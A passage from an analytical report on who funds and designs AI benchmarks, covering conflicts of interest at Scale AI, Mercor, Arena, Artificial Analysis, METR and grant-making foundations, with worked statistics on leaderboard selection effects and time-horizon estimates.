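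The deal could not have affected the choice of HLE's public questions, which the organisers had released months earlier. Anyone can download them and run the test, as Artificial Analysis does, so others would soon discover a false score from Scale. The deal poses a greater risk to the private questions. The organisers keep one set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public exam, and they collected a second from late contributors for future evaluations. Scale also holds the private parts of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it released after the deal. Access to any of these would give Meta an advantage that outsiders could not detect from the scores. To rule out such access, outsiders would need to see terms stating what Meta may see as a part-owner of Scale, similar to those Epoch AI published for FrontierMath.

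Scale's published rankings are mixed evidence on whether it favors Meta, one of its owners. Meta's Muse Spark places the company third among developers in the Scale HLE scores that Wikipedia lists for 1 May 2026. A later version of Muse Spark ranks first on Scale's SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, but the newest Claude and GPT models are missing. A tester could help an owner by leaving out rivals, though slow updates could produce the same gap.

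The best evidence that Meta's high scores are genuine comes from tests Scale does not run. Muse Spark 1.2 leads one of Mercor's benchmarks, and another Meta model is effectively tied for first on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval. Strong models would explain all of these results, and nothing published so far shows that Scale has favoured Meta, its shareholder.

The Nature paper's declaration of interests mentions none of this. The organisers submitted the paper in May 2025, a month before the deal, but it appeared in January 2026 with Wang still listed under Scale AI and credited as one of three senior supervisors. The omission probably did not affect the results, since the paper's main table includes no Meta model.

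### Mercor's APEX

Mercor began as a recruiting company and now supplies experts to AI developers. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which it also ranks. The amount each pays is not public, so readers cannot compare a developer's spending with its position on the leaderboard.

The name APEX stands for AI Productivity Index. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists four tests, and says that Mercor's experts and industry partners built all the tasks:

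| Benchmark | Work covered | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | Written answers in investment banking, corporate law, management consulting and medicine | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 75.6% |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in banking, law and consulting, using office software | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 75.5% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | Claude Opus 5.5, 67.6% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting with spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software | Claude Opus 5.5, 61.8% |

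Mercor says it chose its fields because the tasks are "economically valuable". OpenAI gives the same reason for GDPval, but its list is different. If Mercor had started with the GDPval occupations that have the largest total wages, it would have chosen general managers, registered nurses and software developers. Investment banking, corporate law and consulting employ far fewer people and pay them much more. Their output is mostly documents and spreadsheets, which a model can produce and graders can assess with a marking guide.

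Mercor also sells the work of experts in these fields. A developer whose model does badly on corporate law can hire Mercor's lawyers to write training tasks, and the APEX page has a "Work with us" button above the results. This incentive could plausibly bias which fields APEX covers, though a vendor that only wanted to measure expensive work might choose the same ones. Accounting, which Mercor added later, employs many more people than investment banking.

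The rankings show no clear favourite. Claude models lead three of the tests and a Meta model leads the fourth, but several of the leads are within the margin of error. In accounting, Claude Opus 5.5 is less than four points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and each score has a margin of error of about four points. All three developers have bought from Mercor, so someone looking for a motive could suspect any of these results.

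Outsiders can check part of Mercor's work because the company provides data and code for every test except the accounting one, for which it offers a paper and a blog post. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of APEX-Agents, with 452 tasks and three attempts at each.

### Long documents and freelance projects

Surge AI, another vendor, tests careful reading in its benchmark GDP.pdf. This is a narrower skill than carrying a project through, which APEX-Agents requires. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks from ten professional fields, and in each the model must answer from long documents of the kind people use at work. The documents total 4,592 pages. In Artificial Analysis' version, an answer counts only if it meets all of the criteria for its task.

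The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing complete jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisers of HLE, released it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and product design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

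GPT-5, which had scored 38.8 per cent on GDPval a month earlier, succeeded on under 2 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects. These are whole projects, often involving drawings or video, while most GDPval tasks require a single document. Both results could be accurate, but they gave the public opposite impressions of how much paid work AI could do. Each impression suited the benchmark's sponsor, since OpenAI sells models to employers and Scale AI sells data to developers whose models still fall short. The choice of tasks was enough to produce each result, without either company having to favour a particular model.

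### An experiment with artificial vendors

A vendor could also favour its customers without meaning to. If the same experts write training data and judge the tests, they may prefer models that have learned to answer as they would. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two imaginary vendors, using GPT-4o in place of the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the other. They chose these models because their Chatbot Arena ratings were almost the same, so neither vendor should have had much better experts.

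Each vendor answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then took two copies of a small model from the French company Mistral and fine-tuned one on each set of answers, which means that they continued its training on those examples. Both copies responded to 805 new queries, and each vendor judged which response was better:

| Judge | Preferred the GPT-4o-trained model | Preferred the Claude-trained model |
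|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Changing only the judge moved the Claude-trained model's share by nearly 12 percentage points. The two models were 7 Elo points apart when GPT-4o was the judge and 81 apart when Claude was. With about 800 comparisons per judge, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. An access advantage can't explain it either, because the vendors had shared no test questions with their customers.

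The experiment does not show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 verdicts, divided by different totals. If the Claude-trained model was better on 61 per cent of the queries, Claude judged correctly and GPT-4o underrated that model, but if the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was right and all the bias was Claude's. Judges with no part in the training could have distinguished between these cases.

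It is also unclear how far the result applies to human experts. In the simulation, one AI model wrote all of a vendor's answers and did all of its judging, so the answers and judgments reflected the same preferences. A real vendor employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and a developer mixes their work with data from many other sources. Both differences should weaken the effect. But Bansal and Maini modelled only the mildest problem, in which everyone acts in good faith. A real vendor could reuse training tasks in its tests, or choose test topics on which a customer's model does well.

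How much taste can affect scores also depends on the marking method. It can matter most when a judge picks the better of two answers, less when a marking guide leaves room for judgment, and little when software compares a short answer with a key, as in HLE. Bansal and Maini write that they do not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini works for DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so the experiment also has a commercial connection. Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers and separate the staff who sell training data from those who run tests.

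### Fresh tasks and what they cost

Vendors can make a good case for building benchmarks themselves. A useful test needs a steady supply of new questions, and expert tasks are expensive. A vendor has already found, screened and trained the experts, so it can write another hundred tasks for much less than a university starting from nothing. It can also keep the tasks private. As long as it sells to several rival developers, it has a reason to treat them evenly, because an openly rigged ranking would drive away the customers it put at a disadvantage.

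Some evidence that fresh tasks are worth having comes from Mercor, which adds its own new tasks to well-known public benchmarks. BrowseComp tests whether an AI agent can find obscure information on the web:

| Model | Original BrowseComp | With Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | −26.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | −28.0 |
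| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | −37.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | −36.1 |

The five models' scores span six points on the original version and 26 on the extended version, where a different model leads. Perhaps some developers had tuned their models to the public questions, or perhaps Mercor's tasks are harder and separate strong models from weaker ones. It may also be that some developers had bought similar tasks from Mercor for training, in which case their models' scores may have fallen less. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, and a list of what each developer had bought would help distinguish them.

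Organisations other than vendors can also afford such tests. OpenAI paid for GDPval, and Epoch AI pays for much of its work with donations. Artificial Analysis (2026), which does not sell training data as its main business, added a private test of office projects to its index in September, along with Surge AI's GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond together make up 15 per cent of the current index. Neither is private, so the vendor tests with the most influence on that ranking lack the main protection that vendors offer.

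Secrecy would also have made the exam's faults much harder to find. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check HLE because the questions and answers were public. FrontierMath's problems stayed private, and a year and a half passed before Epoch AI announced that many contained fatal errors. Keeping tasks private protects them from being used in training, but the vendor's customers and the public then have to trust its answer key.

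## Arena: prompts from the public, revenue from the companies ranked

Arena gets its tasks free from visitors to its website, who also do the grading, whereas Mercor and Scale AI pay experts to write tasks. The site, originally called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and AI developers are now among Arena's paying customers.

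### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer. There is no answer key, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, which is a positive number, and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins is:

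P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose model A wins two-thirds of its battles with B, and B wins three-quarters of its battles with C. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 6 / (6 + 1), or 86 per cent, of battles, even if the two have never been compared. Arena converts strengths into ratings on a scale like the one in chess, where a tenfold difference in strength is worth 400 points. A is therefore 120 points above B and 311 above C. A model with a 20-point lead should win only about 53 per cent of the time.

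### What the public asks

Anyone can submit prompts, and Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports over 10 million contributors. Much of the published evidence on what they ask comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena, and others are at universities including Princeton and Stanford.

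They write that software developers are overrepresented among the users, which may produce too many puzzles, mathematics problems and trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry". In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025. Arena has since released some battles sorted by occupation.

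Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, a few pages of text, which is too short for many of the documents that professionals work from. Arena voters also may not know whether an answer is correct, whereas GDPval's graders judged work in their own occupation.

The data vendor Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52 per cent of them, and concluded that users reward answers that look impressive. Surge competes with Arena for developers' money, and its judges may have cared more about accuracy than the users did. Arena does adjust its formula for an answer's style. Scale AI tried another approach with a rival voting site in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the site ranks models separately by region, profession and age group, so a lawyer could see what other lawyers prefer.

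The mix of prompts on Arena affects the ranking and keeps changing, though nobody at Arena chooses it. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and gradually replaced one kind with the other. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the rest, because its old results still counted but it was never tested on the new tasks. They also found that the real site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

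### Llama 4 and the private variants

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. People who tried the released model were puzzled that it seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena had ranked an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In Surge AI's example, this version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena also published over 2,000 of the battles and added the public version of Maverick to the site.

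Meta had tested many other versions. Singh and colleagues audited 243 models from 42 developers using records of about 2 million battles. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' responses about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google, but none from an academic lab. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. A developer could compare the private results and release the best performer, and Arena published nothing about the others.

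*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that LMArena gave large companies special treatment. LMArena's rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it says any developer could test as many variants as LMArena had capacity for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and that they found out about the testing of multiple variants only when they asked the organisers in November 2024. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

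### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the highest score raises the expected result even when all the variants are equally good. If two variants both have a true rating of 1200, but chance makes each score 1190 or 1210 with equal probability, a developer that enters one of them will get 1200 on average. A developer that enters both and publishes the higher score gets 1190 only if both score low, which happens one time in four, so its average is 0.75 × 1210 + 0.25 × 1190 = 1205.

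The gain grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 rating points. After 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 rating points. If errors follow a bell curve, the expected gains for identical variants are:

| Variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
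|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the last figure in the table. Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in a simulation but reported them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the variants' ratings arbitrarily. The objection is sound because the gain in such a simulation is proportional to the spread.

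Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

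Meta's 27 variants presumably differed in quality as well as luck. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) and each variant had 1,000 votes, the top scorer would be about 46 points above the average variant, with around 35 points from quality and 11 from luck. As LMArena says, fresh votes after release would remove the 11 points. It argues that the rest is a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

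The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the 35 points reflect a more useful model or one better adapted to Arena's voters. Collecting more votes from the same public would not settle this. The experimental Maverick might well have kept its high rating however many people voted, because voters did prefer its answers. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address developers' freedom to pick the top-scoring model and hide the other scores. He added that the hidden scores would help outsiders judge how good a developer is at building useful models.

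### Who receives the prompts

Arena sends each prompt to the models that answer it, so developers that run their own models can collect the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent.

Private variants increased a developer's share, as did the rate at which Arena showed its models. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3 per cent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the total, rather than the 8.8 per cent it attributed to the study. But the 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models,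 and adding open-weight ones brings it to nearly 39 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

To see what the data was worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

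| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112 per cent in relative terms, but MMLU scores did not improve. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent Arena. ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's, but a model trained on Arena data might gain less with human voters.

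If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the gain would be about 200 rating points, far more than a developer could get by luck from 50 variants. A leading model would probably gain less, because its training already includes a lot of conversation. Still, access to the prompts may be a bigger advantage than selective publication. Also, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Training on the prompts may make a model more helpful to the people who ask such things, but it also gives its developer an advantage on the next month's test over developers with less access.

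### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena left LMSYS, the research collective that had run it, for its own website in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the move would give it more independence. Two Berkeley postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica then turned it into a company, which they incorporated in April 2025. Investors have since put in $450 million:

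| Date | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments | about $0.6 billion |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

The May 2025 valuation is derived from a Reuters report that the company's value had tripled by January. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). UC Investments manages the University of California's money, so the university where Arena began now owns part of the company.

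In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results from Arena's users. Customers also get samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a full year, reached $30 million in December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if a few large developers stopped buying.

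Angelopoulos has said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. Like them, it ranks its own customers and sells them material for improving their models, but it gets its raw material from unpaid members of the public. When it raised its first funding round, LMArena wrote that commercial sustainability should never come "at the cost of community trust". There is no evidence that a customer has bought a higher rank, and because voting is anonymous, that would be difficult to do without altering the votes or the calculation. But paying customers can learn more than others about what the voters like.

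Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026 and adopt some of Singh and colleagues' recommendations. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. If a score includes votes cast before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under LMArena's previous rules, this applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

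But Arena did not accept the two recommendations that would restrict developers most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private result and to limit the number of variants tested at once, for example to three. Arena still reports private results only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant during testing, and only the system's capacity limits the number of variants. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. Up to 80 per cent of battles can include an unreleased model, so members of the public may spend much of their time testing products in development.

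Arena also decides which kinds of work get a leaderboard. It now has separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images, video and AI agents, all areas where developers have products to sell. These are also popular uses of AI, so the list is weak evidence that customers influenced Arena's choices. Advertising is a less obvious motive for the Alignment Index, added in October 2026 and meant to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

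### Artificial Analysis and the weights of an index

Artificial Analysis mostly runs tests that other organisations wrote, and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. It shapes what the index measures by choosing the tests and setting their weights. HLE-Diamond counts for 10 per cent of the index and GDP.pdf for 5 per cent, so a model that improves by 20 points on HLE-Diamond's academic questions gains two points on the index, while the same improvement on GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of long professional documents, adds one.

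Such choices can affect what developers work on. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful new benchmarks. If academic questions count for a tenth of a prominent ranking, a developer has a reason to buy training data from academics. Data vendors therefore stand to gain when an index includes their tests, even if they have no say in what it includes.

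Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions and carries out private testing, and its customers include AI developers. This gives it a conflict of interest similar to Arena's, but customers could exert influence through the small staff that sets the weights in its index, whereas Arena's weights follow from what millions of people ask. Suppose one model leads another by 12 points on HLE-Diamond and trails it by 12 on GDP.pdf. Moving five percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would shift the gap between the models' index scores by 1.2 points, enough to reverse a one-point lead. Readers could not tell from the index alone whether a customer's interests had influenced the change.

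## METR and government institutes: tasks paid for by foundations and states

Arena and Artificial Analysis both earn money from companies whose models they rank. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI systems, takes no payment from those companies and is funded mostly by donations. Its best-known chart shows the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubling every few months. Governments also pay for AI tests, partly through METR. Each of these donors and governments has reasons to want some abilities measured before others, even though none of them sells a model.

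### Where METR gets its tasks

METR's measure is the time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human working time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the file that is a shell script |
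| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a program that converts data from one format to another |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

METR's researchers assembled all three. They added SWAA to measure early models such as GPT-2, which would fail longer tasks. They also took one task from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

METR also bought tasks from outsiders, offering $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, so an eight-hour task earned its author $2,400. It paid out over $100,000, enough for roughly 330 hours' worth of tasks at that rate, and stopped taking submissions in November 2024. Authors had to keep their tasks off the public web and away from chatbots that might train on them. In an early wish list, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours and preferred ones an agent could do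 by writing code or using the command line, which gave people little reason to submit tests of skills such as negotiation or teaching.

METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to time the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, and for 21 tasks the researchers relied on estimates. To get a model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to its successes and failures:

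P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Its input is zero when t equals h, which gives a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and completes 80 per cent of tasks one-fifth that length, or 24 minutes, a typical ratio in the study. The formula then predicts that it will complete 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

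By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. The best model's horizon doubled roughly every seven months in between.

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of two-hour tasks could therefore have given it a much longer or shorter horizon.

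### How a search for danger selects tasks

METR published its evaluation resources in 2024 to test for "potentially dangerous autonomous capabilities". The bounty guide's examples are a model finding security holes in a network and a model copying itself onto a new server. METR also worries about AI that speeds up AI research, which RE-Bench tests directly. All of these tasks are done on a computer. Many employers would care whether a model could do a company's bookkeeping, but METR would learn little from this about whether people could lose control of the model.

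Grading narrows the choice of tasks further. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that software can score every task in the suite, and that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts, works best on such tasks. This gives a reason to expect faster progress on METR's tasks than on work that software can't score.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues that the messier half should have been the headline result, because it is closer to real work and no model passed more than 30 per cent of it. That is a fair objection to reading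 the horizon as a level of ability. It is a weaker objection to the trend, although even the messier tasks came from the same suite and were scored automatically.

In 2025, METR also compared horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. The best models had horizons of an hour or more on many coding and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software would have a six-minute horizon in the weaker field.

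The choice of tasks can change the apparent speed of progress. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024. They suspect that SWE-bench's estimates of how long the easier tasks take people are too low, which may explain part of the difference.

### The suite in 2026

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how the estimates changed for models it had already tested:

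| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

After METR updated its tasks, older models looked worse and recent ones better, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance. It says such shifts are natural when an organisation updates its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". For GDPval, by contrast, OpenAI used a rule based on government statistics to fix the occupations in advance. METR made no money from the faster trend, but anyone using the chart to forecast would have predicted an earlier date for every milestone.

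The new suite soon became too easy, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* called it "nearly saturated". It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that level, small decisions in the analysis greatly affect the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

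Two outside analyses suggest how far to trust the chart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The original study left out the failed attempts, although people failed almost half of their attempts at its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

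Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. Using results from 26 models on the 228 tasks, they found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases on the chart.

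METR's next update came on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and some that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, though METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

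METR's narrow coverage seems to come partly from its mission, not just from its requirement for automatic grading. When it dropped that requirement and had people grade these tasks, it still chose them for their relevance to automating AI research. If it had chosen software only because programs can grade it, one would expect these tasks to come from many kinds of work.

### What METR accepts and refuses

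METR's listed donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down gifts from employees of the leading ones. It receives state money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office.

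METR does accept free model access and computing credits, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that several developers give it continuing free access for research even when it is not evaluating one of their models. The credits are valuable because METR runs each model six times on every task, and some tasks take a person days to complete. The companies are therefore sponsors too, although their support is in kind.

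A company could use this position by withdrawing credits after a bad result or by withholding a model until release. It would have less influence over the tasks, which METR chooses and largely keeps private. The gaps in METR's results also don't suggest that it favours one developer. In the summer of 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which come from three different developers, as recent models without a published horizon. It gave limited capacity as the general reason for such gaps.

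METR refuses the companies' money, so it depends on donors who share its concerns. Its *November 2025 progress report* asked for around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. A donor worried about losing control of AI has much more reason to pay for tests of autonomous research than for tests of payroll software. This can affect which tasks are covered even if donors don't dictate any of them, because an organisation with a different mission would attract different donors.

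### Open Philanthropy's $25 million call

The same concerns shaped one of the largest known programmes of grants for AI benchmarks. In November 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per grant and closed the call in July 2024 after committing $25 million, which is 50 times the prize money for Humanity's Last Exam. Coefficient Giving reports that a parallel call for other research on the likely effects of AI closed after committing $2 million.

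Coefficient Giving wanted benchmarks that would show whether agents could soon replace people in professions that employ a large share of workers, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly accelerate research, especially on AI. It hoped that both sceptics and worriers would change their minds if the results contradicted their views, so it asked for realistic tasks, some of which would take an expert several hours, and for scores that would rise gradually rather than jump from near zero to near perfect.

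Coefficient Giving was unusually willing to accept benchmarks that were inconvenient to run. A benchmark could have only 10 or 20 tasks, rely on human graders, and cost thousands of dollars per task to run. In one of its example tasks, an agent had to produce a dinner for four by ordering the ingredients online and hiring a human cook to help.

The call also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, tests of their values or fairness, and projects that apply AI to a good cause, such as helping doctors or translating neglected languages. A funder can reasonably leave those subjects to others, but these exclusions limited what the tasks would cover before any applicant had written one.

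At least two of the grants went to work that earlier benchmarks already covered in part:

- Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a benchmark of software engineering led by Karthik Narasimhan, one of the researchers behind SWE-bench.
- Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*.

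The first grant paid for more tests in the best-covered occupation, while the second extended coverage beyond programming to two occupations with very large payrolls. Together they make up only about 6 per cent of the $25 million, which is too little to show how the rest was divided.

Narasimhan also builds AI agents, which illustrates a worry Coefficient Giving raised about its own call, that better benchmarks might speed up the development of the systems it feared. A company can use a charity's benchmark to improve its agents' coding as easily as it can use a competitor's. Coefficient Giving decided that the benefits outweighed the risk.

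A later Open Philanthropy call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, ran until April 2025 and offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophic risks, better evaluation methods, and access to models for outsiders. Epoch AI's *Our funding* records that the foundation also gave $70,000 in March 2025 for FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the 2023 call, now works at METR, one of many personal ties in this small field.

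### What governments have paid for

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for the government and supplies tools to other evaluators. In late 2024 it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities in autonomous agents, much as METR had done. It has used METR's standard format for tasks, and METR now runs its own suite on Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. A shared format lets one organisation reuse another's tasks with little extra work, which also makes the two likely to measure the same things. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

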